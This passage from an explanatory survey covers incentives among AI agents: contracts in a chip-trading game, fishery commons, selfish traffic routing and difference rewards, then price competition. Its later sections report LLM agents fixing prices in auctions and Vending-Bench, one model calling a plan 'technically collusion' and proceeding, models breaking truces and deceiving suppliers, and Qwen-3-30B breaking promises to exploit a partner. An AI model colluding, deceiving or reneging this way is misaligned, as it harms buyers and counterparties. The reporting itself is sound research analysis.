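The points contract hardly changed the scores, although it is the closest to sharing rewards. It gives each player a stake in the other's success, which should have encouraged them to help each other. GPT-4.1 agents accepted every points contract in the game with promises, but on the boards where only Blue needed help, they never reached a result in which both players did better than they could have done alone. Even with a stake in the outcome, the agents still had to work out which chips to provide and when, and these models were often bad at that.

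Plain-language contracts did harm for a different reason. The players seem to have treated incomplete agreements as sufficient. On boards where each player needed two chips from the other, the contracts covered an average of only 2.6 of the 4 required squares. The players had to trade for the rest, but they proposed fewer than half as many further deals as they did with programmed contracts. When they declined to trade, they cited the existing contract 94% of the time.

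### When a contract gets in the way

A binding contract was most useful to agents with an unreliable partner. Wyse and colleagues paired different models on the boards where each player needs the other. The following totals are the sum of the two players' average scores, out of a possible 140.

| First player and second player | Promises only | Programmed tile contract |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 and Haiku 4.5 | 130.0 | 120.0 |
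| Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4.1 | 133.5 | 119.8 |
| GPT-4.1 and Qwen-3-30B | 8.0 | 101.2 |
| Qwen-3-30B and GPT-4.1 | 54.7 | 113.7 |

When Qwen-3-30B went first, it kept only 6 of its 102 promises to GPT-4.1. It typically used GPT-4.1's chips to finish and then stopped helping. The contract prevented this and roughly doubled the total. Haiku 4.5 kept all its promises to GPT-4.1, and this pair did slightly worse with a contract, though with only 20 boards the difference may be due to chance. Still, it makes sense that agents who already keep their promises have less to gain from fixing every payment in advance.

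### Who enforces the contract

Someone has to make sure that agents pay what they owe. As ways to enforce payment, Willis and colleagues list courts, which suit contracts between people or companies, and smart contracts, programs that carry out an agreement when certain conditions are met. Software agents could also submit programs to act for them, and each could inspect the other's program before committing.

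Automatic payment prevents an agent from breaking the contract later, but a program can enforce only what it can observe. An agent that has sold 60% of its fish has a reason to hide part of its catch, and that reason gets stronger as the share it has sold increases.

A plain-language contract also needs a judge. Wyse and colleagues checked 1,155 moves their judge had approved and found only 3 mistakes, though this figure leaves out any moves the judge wrongly refused. The game was also simple enough for the judge to check each move against a board and a short conversation. A contract to "help with the research" would leave the judge much more room for error.

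### Who is left out

A contract aligns the interests only of those who sign it. Suppose two of the five agents at the lake agree to split their catches equally. Each extra ton they catch now reduces their combined catch next month by only 0.8 tons, so they continue to overfish. If three agents sign, the reduction is 1.2 tons, so they hold back. The two outsiders can keep overfishing, and each gains 0.4 tons from every ton that a signer leaves in the lake.

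This gives each agent a reason to stay out and let the others sign. Suppose all five agents sign in an overfished lake and each leaves one more ton. Each gives up 1 ton and gets back 2, a net gain of 1. But an agent that stays out while the other four sign gives up nothing and gains 1.6 tons. The agents can avoid this problem by agreeing that the contract takes effect only if everyone signs, because an agent that refuses then loses the whole benefit. They would still need a rule for agents that arrive later, such as the newcomer that disrupted GovSim.

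People outside the negotiation may lose out entirely. If the factory owners in GovSim's river version share their profits, they have a reason to keep the water clean enough for their own production, but no added reason to care about a town downstream.

### Would agents agree?

The agents in Wyse and colleagues' game signed 86% of the contracts they negotiated, so reluctance to sign was not the main obstacle. The terms depended heavily on which agent needed the other's help. On boards where only Blue needed help, the programmed tile contract raised Blue's average score by 68% but did not significantly change Red's, so a strictly selfish Red would have had no reason to sign it.

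A payment can make it worthwhile for one agent to help another. In one negotiation over points, Blue needed a red chip that was worth 5 points to Red. Red first asked for 20 points if Blue finished, and they settled on 18. Both could gain from this deal, since Blue would otherwise have scored nothing. When GPT-4.1 agents could see each other's position and chips, Red secured a net 12.9 points on average, compared with 5.1 when they couldn't. The extra information helped Red bargain for more, but the payment only moved points from Blue to Red.

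Agreement is harder when one agent already controls the resource. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) extends a GovSim-style game with an agent that has the right to take everything left in the pool. This agent would have to give up some of its power to join an equal-sharing contract, so the others would probably have to pay it to join.

Agents can vote down rules that would save their group. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026) describes a newer version of the fishery in which five agents discuss laws, write them as short programs and vote on them. The laws can fine agents for overfishing, move fish between them or expel a member. In the harshest setting, fishing alone can't support all five. The agents wrote laws that would have saved the group, including some that removed members, but voted them down.

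## Choosing roads in congested traffic

Drivers on a busy road slow one another down, but they do no lasting damage, unlike the agents in GovSim that run down a stock of fish. If we know how traffic affects the travel time on each road, we can calculate how much time a group loses when each driver takes their own fastest route. The same mathematics applies to data packets in a communication network.

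### Two roads between two towns

In an example that goes back to the economist Arthur Pigou, 1,000 drivers travel from one town to another. A wide road always takes 1 hour. The travel time on a narrow road, in hours, equals the fraction of drivers who use it, so the trip takes half an hour with 500 drivers and an hour with all 1,000.

The narrow road is faster as long as anyone is on the wide one, so drivers keep switching until all of them are on the narrow road. In this equilibrium, everyone's trip takes an hour.

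If a fraction x of the drivers use the narrow road, the average time in hours is:

(1 − x) × 1 + x × x = 1 − x + x²

The average travel time is lowest when x is one-half. Half the drivers then take an hour and half take 30 minutes, for an average of 45 minutes. This is a Pareto improvement on the equilibrium, because 500 drivers save 30 minutes and nobody takes longer.

It doesn't last, though, because each driver on the wide road would rather be on the narrow one. Suppose 800 drivers are on the narrow road and another joins them. The newcomer saves 12 minutes, but each of the 800 takes 3.6 seconds longer, which adds up to 48 minutes. A self-interested driver counts only the 12 minutes and switches, while a cooperatively motivated driver who knew about the 48-minute delay to others would stay on the wide road.

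### The price of anarchy

The price of anarchy, which Trivedi and colleagues calculated for auctions, can also measure how much selfish routing slows traffic. For traffic, it is total travel time in equilibrium divided by the lowest possible total, so a higher number is worse. In Pigou's example, it is 1 divided by 3/4, or 4/3.

Roughgarden and Tardos (2001), in *How Bad is Selfish Routing?*, proved that the ratio never exceeds 4/3 in any network where the delay on each road is a linear function of its traffic, meaning a fixed amount plus an amount proportional to the number of cars. They also assume that each driver is a negligible part of the traffic.

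Their proof builds up the best possible routing in two steps. The first step removes half the equilibrium traffic from every road. With linear delays, this is the best way to route half as many drivers. Their total travel time is at least a quarter of the equilibrium total, because half the drivers remain and their delays fall by no more than half. The second step adds the other half of the drivers. Counting the delay to others, each of them adds at least one driver's equilibrium travel time, so together they add at least half the equilibrium total. The best total is therefore at least three-quarters of the equilibrium total, which means the equilibrium total is at most 4/3 of the best. In Pigou's example, the first 500 drivers take 250 hours on the narrow road and the other 500 take 500 hours on the wide one.

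The assumption of linear delays matters a great deal. Suppose the narrow road takes x¹⁰ hours, so that it stays almost clear until it is nearly full and then jams. All the drivers still end up on it and take an hour. But if about 213 of them took the wide road, the rest would need only 5.5 minutes and the average would fall to 17 minutes. The price of anarchy is then about 3.5, and steeper delays can raise it without limit. However, Roughgarden and Tardos found that, for any delays that never fall as traffic grows, the total travel time when drivers choose selfishly is no more than the best possible total for twice as much traffic.

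At the other extreme, selfish route choice does no harm when travel time on every road is proportional to its traffic, with no fixed part. The equilibrium is then also the routing with the lowest total travel time.

The guarantee is weaker for a small group of agents. When a limited number of drivers each send all their traffic down one route, total travel time in the worst equilibrium can be 2.5 times the minimum, even with linear delays. Ten agents that share a few servers are probably closer to this case than to a motorway with thousands of drivers.

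### A new road that slows everyone down

In 1968, the mathematician Dietrich Braess noticed that an extra road can make every trip longer. Suppose 4,000 drivers travel from Start to End, and each can go through either A or B. The roads from Start to A and from B to End are narrow, and each takes as many minutes as the number of cars on it divided by 100. The roads from Start to B and from A to End always take 45 minutes. In equilibrium, 2,000 drivers go each way, and everyone takes 20 + 45 = 65 minutes.

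The city now opens a free link from A to B that takes no time at all. The first driver to go from Start through A and B to End takes about 20 + 20 = 40 minutes and saves 25. If this driver used to go through A, the switch adds traffic only to the road from B to End. The 2,000 drivers already on it each lose a hundredth of a minute, or 20 minutes in all, so the group gains 5 minutes.

As more drivers switch to the link, each one saves less time and delays the others more. The group stops gaining once 500 drivers use the link. But each remaining driver still saves time by switching, because a narrow road would need to carry 4,500 cars to be as slow as the 45-minute alternative, and there are only 4,000. Everyone ends up on the link and takes 40 + 40 = 80 minutes. A driver who went back to an old route would take 85 minutes.

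The link does not have to make traffic worse. If exactly 500 drivers used it, the average trip would take 64.7 minutes, slightly less than before. But those 500 would take 45 minutes while the other 3,500 took 67.5, so others would switch to the link.

In *Auto-Aligning Multiagent Incentives with Global Objectives*, Kwon, Agapiou and colleagues use a version with four drivers and the same times to show that individually sensible goals can conflict. They also mention Westminster City Council's argument that closing the Strand, a London street, to motorists would improve traffic flow. In Seoul, traffic sped up after the city removed an expressway. Such cases fit the paradox but don't prove it, since people also make fewer car trips when a road closes.

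### Why rewarding everyone for the total works badly

A company that ran all the cars could try to avoid these losses by changing the cars' goals. Suppose the cars are learning agents, which try different routes and come to favour those that bring higher rewards. The obvious choice is to give every car the same reward, the negative of the group's total travel time, so that a car raises its own reward when it lowers the total.

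A car can hardly tell when its choice has helped the group. In Pigou's example, suppose each of the other 999 cars is still experimenting and takes the narrow road with a probability of 80%. On a typical day about 800 of them take it, give or take 13. If our car takes the wide road instead of the narrow one, it saves the group 0.6 hours, but the other cars' random choices move the group's total travel time up or down by about 7.6 hours a day. Our car would have to try each road for more than a thousand days before the difference stood out clearly, and by then the others would have changed their habits.

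Tumer, Agogino and Wolpert's *Learning Sequences of Actions in Collectives of Autonomous Agents* describes this as a signal-to-noise problem that gets worse as the group grows. It defines the "learnability" of a reward as how strongly the reward responds to the agent's own actions compared with those of all the other agents.

A shared reward also takes a lot of communication to deliver. *Collective Intelligence, Data Routing and Braess' Paradox* points out that every router in a data network would need information about the entire network's throughput at every step.

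### Rewarding each agent for the difference it makes

David Wolpert and Kagan Tumer, who worked together at NASA, proposed a reward that keeps the group's goal and removes most of the noise:

difference reward = group's result − group's result without this agent

They called one version the "wonderful life utility", because it compares the world with one in which the agent had never existed.

The second term is calculated without the agent, so the agent's choice doesn't affect it. If the agent switches actions while the others keep theirs, its reward therefore changes by exactly as much as the group's result, and it can raise its reward only by raising that result.

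On Pigou's narrow road, a driver's difference reward is minus the sum of the driver's travel time and the delay the driver causes everyone else there. With 801 cars on the road, that is about −0.8 − 0.8 = −1.6 hours. On the wide road, it is −1 hour, because the driver takes an hour and delays nobody. The table compares the three rewards for the car in the example above.

| Reward, in hours | If the car takes the narrow road | If it takes the wide road | Typical variation on the narrow road |
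|---|---|---|---|
| Own travel time | −0.80 | −1.00 | 0.01 |
| Group's total | −840.6 | −840.0 | 7.6 |
| Difference reward | −1.60 | −1.00 | 0.03 |

A car that learns from its own travel time quickly learns to prefer the narrow road, which is worse for the group. The group's total and the difference reward both favour the wide road by 0.6 hours, but a car can easily detect this only from the difference reward. As cars leave the narrow road, the difference reward for using it rises, reaching −1 when half the cars remain there, which is the best division.

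This is like charging B for the burden it puts on the storage system in the first section. The agent still pursues a self-interested subgoal, but it now has to take into account the harm it causes the others.

Difference rewards don't guarantee the best result in every problem. Wolpert (2003), in *Theory of Collective Intelligence*, notes that the equilibria under these rewards are the points where no agent can improve the total by changing its own action alone, so two agents might still improve it by changing together. Endriss and colleagues' traders got stuck similarly when they could move only one item at a time.

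### Tolls

A city can't change what human drivers want, but it can charge each driver a toll equal to the value of the delay they cause others. A selfish driver then faces the same choice as a car with a difference reward. When traffic is split evenly between Pigou's two roads, each driver on the narrow road delays the others by half an hour in total, so the toll should be the value of half an hour. The narrow road takes 30 minutes and its toll is worth another 30, which together match the hour on the wide road, so nobody has a reason to switch.

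The principle applies well beyond this example. Roughgarden and Tardos explain that when each extra car on a road adds at least as much to total travel time as the one before, the best routing is an equilibrium among drivers who count the delay they cause others as well as their own. On Braess's roads, tolls that charge drivers for the delay they cause others would lead 500 drivers to use the new link, while closing it would return everyone to a 65-minute trip.

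Drivers may still dislike tolls, because at first they gain nothing. In Pigou's example, each driver's travel time plus any toll is still worth an hour. The whole saving goes to the city, which collects the value of 250 hours a day in tolls. If the city divides this equally among the 1,000 drivers, each ends up better off by the value of 15 minutes.

A toll paid in money will also tend to move poor drivers to the slow road, even some who are in a hurry, much as food banks with few shares can miss out on food they badly need.

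Tumer and colleagues compare the difference reward to a kind of toll associated with Vickrey. A designer who writes the agents' rewards doesn't need to collect money or find out what the agents' time is worth. Tumer and colleagues stress that the designer also doesn't need an auction to make the agents honest, because they have no prior interests to hide.

### Early experiments

Tumer and colleagues tested the idea on agents that learned sequences of moves on a grid. Agents with difference rewards did better than both agents that pursued their own natural rewards and agents that all received the group's total reward. The researchers also report that in earlier work, groups with difference rewards sometimes reached good solutions orders of magnitude faster than groups with a shared reward.

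The method was also tested on data networks, which are closer to road traffic. Routers commonly send each packet along the path that currently has the lowest cost for that packet, which is a selfish rule in the sense used here. In the simulations in *Avoiding Braess' Paradox through Collective Intelligence*, routing costs under this rule were up to 32% higher than under a method based on Wolpert and Tumer's theory, even though the selfish rule had more information. Adding capacity sometimes slowed the network under the selfish rule, as in Braess' paradox, but not under the new method. The 32% figure is the largest gap, not the average, and the method's inventors ran the tests themselves.

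### Self-driving cars that learn their routes

Psarou, Gorczyca and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to self-driving cars in *Autonomous vehicles need social awareness to find optima in multi-agent reinforcement learning*. They began with a simulated network of 22 drivers and two routes. Drivers on the shorter route have to give way at a junction to those on the slightly longer one. The researchers chose the network so that the shorter route is best for every driver and for the group. The price of anarchy is therefore 1, and selfish drivers should lose nothing.

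Ten of the drivers then switched to self-driving cars that had to learn their routes from scratch. Cars that learned only from their own travel times failed to settle on the shorter route. Across three learning methods, they averaged 62 to 66 seconds, and the human drivers averaged 64 to 70. Psarou and colleagues then added a heavily weighted term for the delay each car caused others. The cars' averages fell to 58 or 59 seconds and the humans' to 51 or 52.

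The selfish cars' interests did not conflict in this network. The cars did badly because they were all learning at once and confusing one another. The extra term apparently gave each car a clearer signal of which route was better.

The benefit nearly disappeared on a map of a real town, Saint-Arnoult, with 111 travellers, 10 of whom had self-driving cars. Total travel time fell by 5 seconds, from 27,494 to 27,489, which is well within the variation between runs. Six of the ten cars became faster and four slower, and one car accounted for most of the group's improvement. The result is too small to show a gain for the whole system, although Psarou and colleagues present it as one.

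A larger study followed in October 2026. Psarou, Rams and colleagues (2026), in *Collective Autonomous Vehicle Routing Needs Social Awareness for Coexistence with Human Drivers*, simulated 1,035 vehicles in the German city of Ingolstadt and 523 in the French town of Provins. Human drivers first settled into their habits over 300 simulated days. Some then switched to self-driving cars, which learned for another 10,000 days while the remaining humans kept to their habits. Each car's reward was:

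reward = −own travel time − β × delay caused to everyone else

The weight β sets how much a car takes others into account. At 0 the car is selfish, and at 1 it receives the full difference reward. The table shows results for Ingolstadt when 40% of cars are self-driving, compared with travel times before self-driving cars were introduced.

| Reward for the self-driving cars | Human drivers | Self-driving cars | All vehicles |
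|---|---|---|---|
| Own travel time only | 1.66% slower | 3.74% faster | 0.50% faster |
| β = 0.1 for every car | 1.06% slower | 3.79% faster | 0.88% faster |
| β = 0.1 for the most influential 40% | 1.25% slower | 3.78% faster | 0.76% faster |
| β = 0.1 for the most influential 10% | 1.50% slower | 3.78% faster | 0.61% faster |

Even the selfish cars reduced total travel time here. They found better routes than the humans they replaced, and the time they saved outweighed the delays they caused the remaining human drivers. This was not a Pareto improvement, because those drivers were worse off.

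The social term cut the human drivers' loss by about a third. This is the most convincing improvement, since their results varied by only about 0.2 percentage points between runs. The improvement for all vehicles, 0.38 points, is no larger than the variation across the three runs. The self-driving cars' gain was 0.05 points in results that varied by 0.7, which gives little support to Psarou and colleagues' claim that these cars also benefited from acting socially.

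Larger weights did harm. When β rose from 0.1 to 0.2, the human drivers gained another 0.1 points, but the self-driving cars lost 1.3 and the whole system lost 0.5, which left it slightly worse off than with selfish cars. At 0.5, travel times worsened further for the self-driving cars and the whole system.

That is surprising, because theory favours a weight of 1. On Pigou's two roads, a weight of 0.1 would achieve only a third of the saving possible with a weight of 1. One possible explanation is noise. In a detailed traffic simulation, removing one car can shift hundreds of other trips by a few seconds, and a larger weight makes these shifts a larger part of the reward. Another possibility is that the cars settled together into a pattern that no single car could improve. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations, so an operator would have to find a good weight by trial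 and error.

### Knowing what would have happened

Calculating a car's difference reward requires knowing how the day would have gone without that car. Psarou and colleagues simulated the day again with the car removed and every other route unchanged. With about 400 self-driving cars and 10,000 days of learning, this takes about 4 million extra simulations.

They reduced the number of extra runs by giving the social reward only to the cars whose choices seemed to affect total travel time most. Rewarding the top 40% of cars preserved about two-thirds of the benefit to human drivers. This took about 2.5 million extra runs, including 800,000 to identify those cars.

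The delay a car causes has to be estimated, because nobody can rerun a day on a real road without a particular car. For a single road, a formula may be enough, since the delay is roughly the number of other cars multiplied by how much one extra car slows each of them. A road operator could estimate both from traffic sensors. Across a whole city, the estimate depends on a simulator, and cars trained on a faulty simulator will learn to avoid the wrong roads.

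The simulated counterfactual also keeps every other driver's route fixed. Real drivers would notice if self-driving cars left a road half-empty, and some would switch to it. The Ingolstadt results leave out this reaction, so they may overstate or understate the social reward's effect in practice.

### Whose car takes the slow road?

Difference rewards also require control over the agents' goals. Suppose 300 of Pigou's 1,000 drivers own cars that choose roads using difference rewards, and the others choose selfishly. The 300 cars all take the wide road, because the narrow one still has more than half the traffic. Their trips take 60 minutes, while everyone else's take 42. The average falls from 60 minutes to about 47, and nobody is worse off than when all 1,000 were selfish. Yet any of the 300 owners could save about 18 minutes by switching their car to a selfish setting.

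Something similar happened in Ingolstadt when only the most influential 10% of the self-driving cars had the social reward. Their trips became 0.18% slower than before the change, while the selfish self-driving cars' trips became 4.21% faster. When Psarou and colleagues chose the 10% at random instead, the social cars' trips became 3.45% faster, but human drivers benefited less.

A delivery company can accept this because it owns all its vans and cares about the total, but private owners have no such reason. Kwon and colleagues object to shared goals in general on the same grounds, since people want to shorten their own commute, not the city's average. They study agents that start with their own goals and take on part of one another's losses, an arrangement much like the contracts of Willis and colleagues. Car owners would have to agree to such an arrangement or be paid to accept it. Otherwise,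 a city that wants privately owned cars to spread out will probably need tolls.

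## Sellers that compete or collude on price

Sellers that undercut one another leave each other worse off, just as drivers who all take their own fastest route slow one another down. But the sellers' customers gain by paying less. If the sellers cooperate to keep prices high, their customers pay more, so cooperation within a group can harm people outside it.

### Two sellers and ten buyers

Suppose two agents sell the same bottled drink, which costs them $1 a bottle. Every day ten people each want one bottle. Six of them would pay up to $3 and the other four up to $2. All ten buy from the cheaper seller, or split evenly if the prices are equal.

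If both agents charge $3, each sells three bottles and makes $6. An agent that drops its price to $2.99 sells all six bottles and makes $11.94, while its rival makes nothing. The rival can respond with a lower price, and the undercutting continues until the price is close to the cost of $1. The table shows one day's results at three prices. A buyer's gain is what the bottle is worth to that buyer minus the price.

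| Price | Sellers' profit | Buyers' gain | Total welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| $3 | $12 | $0 | $12 |
| $2 | $10 | $6 | $16 |
| $1 | $0 | $16 | $16 |

At $3, four people go without a drink that is worth more to them than it costs to supply, so total welfare is $4 lower. Raising the price from $1 to $2 only moves money from buyers to sellers. A cooperatively motivated agent that counts only the two sellers as its group should want a price of $3. If it also counts the buyers, it should want at most $2.

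The sellers can hold the price at $3 without a contract if they expect to keep meeting. Suppose each will permanently drop its price to $1 once the other undercuts it. An agent that undercuts makes almost $12 once and nothing afterwards. An agent that holds its price makes $6 a day, so if the market continues for another day with probability w, it expects to make $6/(1 − w) in total, which is at least $12 when w is at least one-half. Collusion works here for the same reason as returned favours, except that buyers pay for it. It is harder to sustain with more sellers. With four, each makes only $3 a day at the high price but could still make almost $12 by undercutting, so w has to be at least three-quarters.

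### From learning algorithms to language models

Economists call it tacit collusion when sellers keep prices high without discussing it. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) showed that simple software can learn to do this. They simulated two sellers that used Q-learning, a form of trial-and-error learning. Lee (2026) recounts in *Who Leads and Who Collects* that the programs settled on prices above the competitive level without communicating. They also learned to punish a price cut and then return to the high price.

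Lee also cites evidence from real markets. Assad and colleagues (2024) found that profit margins at German petrol stations rose after both stations in a local pair adopted pricing software, but not when only one did.

Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, put GPT-4 agents in the market that Calvano and colleagues had built. They told the agents to maximise long-run profit and let them keep short notes over 300 rounds. By Lee's account, the agents soon charged more than the competitive price, although nobody had mentioned coordination. The agents' notes suggested concern about starting a price war.

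### Agents that can discuss prices

Agents that can send messages are often open about fixing prices. *An inquiry into emergent collusion in Large Language Models* describes auctions from 2025 with three buyers and three sellers, all language models told to maximise their own profit over eight rounds. Each trade took place at the midpoint between the buyer's bid and the seller's asking price. The agents had a chat channel, but their instructions included no suggestions for using it.

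Sellers proposed minimum prices to each other and took turns winning. A GPT-4o agent suggested asking 70 while another seller asked 71, then swapping places in the next round. A Claude Sonnet 4 agent told the other sellers that they had pushed the price from 66 to 83.

Another language model, o3, then read the records and scored the conduct out of 10 for illegality. The table shows the share of games in which each developer's models scored 7 or more.

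| Developer | Share of games, by model |
|---|---|
| Alibaba | 57% (Qwen-3 235B) |
| Anthropic | 36% (Claude Opus 4), 32% (Claude Sonnet 4) |
| DeepSeek | 71% (R1), 26% (V3) |
| Google | 39% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |
| Mistral | 47% (Medium 3) |
| OpenAI | 62% (o4-mini), 51% (o3), 23% (GPT-4o) |
| xAI | 75% (Grok 4), 30% (Grok 3 Mini Beta), 19% (Grok 3 Beta) |

These percentages are a poor measure of price-fixing. The judge was one of the models being tested, and it gave high scores to some agreements between a buyer and a seller. In one game where sellers couldn't message each other, a Claude Opus 4 agent arranged with a buyer to ask 40 against a bid of 64, so that they would trade at 52, and the judge scored this 9. Such a deal may shut out other traders, but it isn't collusion among sellers against the buyer.

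### Price agreements between vending machines

Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, runs a much longer simulation called *Vending-Bench 2*. An agent gets $500 and a vending machine, and its score is its bank balance after a simulated year. In a version called Vending-Bench Arena, several agents run machines at the same location. They may trade and work together, but each gets its own score.

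Claude Opus 4.6 formed a cartel in the Arena that raised the price of bottled water to $3, according to Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits*. In May 2026, Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* reported that the newer model still joined cartels, but less than earlier models. A later post, *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*, covers five runs in which only Claude Fable 5 proposed fixing prices. Fable 5 described one plan as "technically collusion" and went ahead with it. Opus 4.8 accepted price-fixing proposals, and GPT-5.5 never did.

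These agreements often broke down. In one game, three models sold drinks that they bought for $1.50 a bottle. GPT-5.6 Sol persuaded the other two to charge at least $2.15, then cut its own price to $2.14, according to a TechCrunch report quoted by Reece (2026). The cut reduced its margin from 65 cents to 64 cents a bottle and gave it a chance to take the other sellers' customers. This hurt the other sellers but left buyers slightly better off.

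Claude Opus 5 broke 11 truces across its runs, while GPT broke two and Kimi broke one, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*. Claude Opus 5 identified price fixing as a possible violation of the Sherman Act, a US competition law, but later proposed price floors.

Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that none of these three newest models colluded, though all of them deceived their suppliers. Opus 5.5 considered collusion about thirty times and rejected it every time, whereas Opus 5 had proposed or joined cartels in all six of its Arena games. Each of the three newest models also made less money in the Arena than alone. GPT-6 Sol, for example, averaged $10,530 instead of $14,428. Competition should lower profits, but each agent probably also had fewer customers in the Arena.

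### Do prompts, identical models or small markets explain it?

The agents in these tests were following instructions to maximise profit. At least one version of the Arena prompt also included a threat to shut down less profitable agents, according to *Andon Labs*, a set of notes on an Anthropic safety document. Lee notes that even seemingly harmless changes of wording affected how much the agents colluded in the GPT-4 experiment.

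However, a ban on collusion in the prompt may not be enough to prevent it. *Institutional AI* (2026), by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, studied pairs of sellers that chose how much to produce. Lee reports that telling the agents not to collude didn't reduce collusion, but outside enforcement did.

Researchers also disagree about whether learning algorithms that charge high prices are coordinating. Some argue that the programs charge these prices only because they haven't tried enough alternatives. Asker and colleagues (2024) found that prices depend on whether an algorithm also learns from what other prices would have earned. A regulator looking for an agreement would care whether the algorithms were coordinating, but buyers pay the same high price either way.

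Most earlier experiments had two sellers, both running the same algorithm. Lee therefore tested markets of four sellers, using models from four companies in different combinations. Each combination had 20 runs of 200 rounds, and the agents couldn't communicate. Each unit cost 1 to supply. The competitive price was 1.33, and the price that maximised the sellers' joint profit was 2.05. If one seller cut its price from 2.05 to 1.50 while the others stayed at 2.05, its profit rose from 0.20 to 0.34 and each rival's fell to 0.08.

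Under Lee's demand formula, buyers would lose more from a successful cartel than sellers would gain. Raising the price from the competitive level to the one that maximizes joint profit increases the four sellers' combined profit from 0.33 to 0.80 but cuts the buyers' gain from 1.02 to 0.36, so total welfare falls from 1.35 to 1.16. The share of buyers who buy nothing rises from under 2% to 24%.

Four copies of Claude Haiku 4.5 captured 79% of the possible gain in profit from colluding, and four copies of Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite captured 72%. DeepSeek's model captured 24%. GPT-5 nano captured none because its agents' prices drifted too far above the joint-profit-maximizing price and drove away too many buyers, not because the agents competed. Both sellers and buyers ended up worse off.

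Mixing models didn't reliably lower prices. Overall, the mixed markets were about as collusive as the single-model markets, although the market with one seller of each model was less collusive than the single-model average. Two GPT sellers were enough to stop prices from settling.

In the mixed markets, Gemini typically charged the most but earned less than DeepSeek and Claude, which charged a few cents less. Once prices had settled, Gemini responded only about one time in five when another seller newly undercut it. Its high prices therefore didn't depend on reliable retaliation, the mechanism in the two-seller example. Lee used each company's cheapest model with as little reasoning as possible, so more capable models may behave differently.

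### Competition that ends in collapse

Sellers can also compete so hard that they damage the market. In *Agent Bazaar*, Karten, Crow and Jin (2026) simulated five firms selling one product for 365 days. Each firm paid $1 per unit and $2 a day in overheads. About 30 customers came each day, and each compared a few random firms and bought from the cheapest.

The firms cannot sustain a price of $1 because of their overheads. If they share 30 customers equally, each sells six units a day and needs a price of about $1.33 to break even. The firms also have little time to recover from mistakes. Each starts with $500 and loses 5% of its cash to a tax each day. Under the paper's profit formula, a firm that bought and sold nothing would run out of money in about 51 days, compared with 250 without the tax.

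Karten and colleagues ran each setting three times. When customers compared three firms, 87% of the firms run by Gemini 3 Flash and 67% of those run by GPT 5.4 went bankrupt, because they undercut each other until they were selling at a loss. The survivors then raised their prices to $3.42 and $3.69, so customers had low prices only briefly before they faced something close to a monopoly. A seller without competitors can overcharge, much as the only buyer in a chain of auctions can underpay.

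None of the firms run by Claude Sonnet 4.6 went bankrupt, and their price held steady at about $1.94, well above the $1.33 they needed to break even with equal sales. Karten and colleagues treat this as a healthy market, but from the customers' side it could also be a mild case of tacit collusion.

### A rule against following prices down

Karten and colleagues tried to prevent the collapse with "stabilising firms", which use the same models but have extra instructions never to sell below cost, including overheads, and not to follow competitors' price cuts. These firms also review their most successful earlier days before choosing a price.

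This worked when each customer saw only one firm. With three stabilising firms out of five, 13% to 20% of firms went bankrupt, depending on the model. But when customers compared three firms, more than 80% of the Gemini and GPT firms still went bankrupt. For GPT, that is worse than with no stabilising firms, although the difference may be due to chance because each setting had only 15 firms. Gemini's bankruptcy rate fell to 7% only when all five firms followed the rule.

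When customers could compare all five prices, more than 65% of firms failed for every model, even with the rule in force everywhere. This is probably because the cheapest firm then gets every customer. A firm that refuses to match a lower price sells nothing but still has to pay its overheads.

The rule also resembles a cartel. If all five firms refuse to follow price cuts, they are doing much of what Lee's agents did when they kept prices high. Prices in the stable markets ranged from $1.45, at which customers paid a little extra to keep several sellers in business, to $2.69, about twice the break-even price.

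Karten and colleagues then trained a small model, Qwen 3.5 9B, to act as a stabilising firm. They used reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model to favour actions that earn a higher score, and reduced the number of other stabilising firms as the model improved. The market's stability score rose from 0.39 to between 0.62 and 0.64, on a scale from 0 to 1, and 68% of ordinary competitors survived, up from none.

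But these training markets lasted only 32 days. With the standard starting cash, a firm could survive that long by doing nothing, so the test shows that the firms quickly stopped losing money but doesn't show that they could stay in business for a year. The price settled near $2, about 50% above break-even.

### One deceiver behind many sellers

Karten and colleagues built a second market, in which 12 sellers offered used cars to 12 buyers for 50 rounds. One deceiver controlled several of the sellers and advertised poor cars as good ones, writing in a different style for each seller. A poor car was worth $5,000, so a buyer who paid $30,000 for one lost $25,000.

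Buyers rated sellers after each purchase, and a seller's reputation was the share of its last ten ratings that were positive. When a false seller's reputation fell below 0.3, the deceiver replaced it with a new one whose reputation started at 0.8. The false sellers were all the same agent, so they cooperated perfectly, and their cooperation harmed the buyers.

The buyers avoided most of the fraud. With three false sellers, less than 5% of the money spent went to the deceiver. With nine, 10% to 17% did, depending on the buyers' model. Bids fell from about ten a round to six, which Karten and colleagues attribute to suspicion. But the number of honest sellers also fell from nine to three, so the buyers had far fewer cars worth bidding on.

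Honest sellers had nearly perfect reputations, while false sellers' reputations fell to between 0.4 and 0.5. The ordinary buyers didn't use this difference consistently. Karten and colleagues therefore told some buyers to check each price and reputation against the description. With six false sellers and Gemini buyers, these instructions reduced the deceiver's share of revenue by about 30%, and the buyers went from heavy losses to almost breaking even.

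Training Qwen as a buyer helped less. Qwen detected 92% of false sellers, up from 88%, although the number of false sellers rose from three to about seven during training. It bought from honest sellers only 17% to 33% of the time.

### What the score rewards

Karten and colleagues rated 20 models from 0 to 1 on an "Economic Alignment Score" that combines results from both markets. The trained Qwen model came first with 0.79, up from 0.47 before training. Hermes 3 405B, which is 45 times larger, scored 0.72, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.60 and GPT 5.4 scored 0.38. Larger models did not always score higher, as Mistral 7B scored 0.57 and Hermes 4 405B scored 0.18. Qwen's lead may not carry over to other markets, because the researchers trained it in the same two simulations, on episodes scored by this measure.

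The score averages four parts: stability, resistance to deception, welfare and profit. The price market doesn't test resistance to deception. Welfare is the market's survival rate, and no part directly measures how much customers pay. Five firms that agreed to charge a steady, high price could therefore score well on stability, welfare and profit.

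## AI agents that trade on people's behalf

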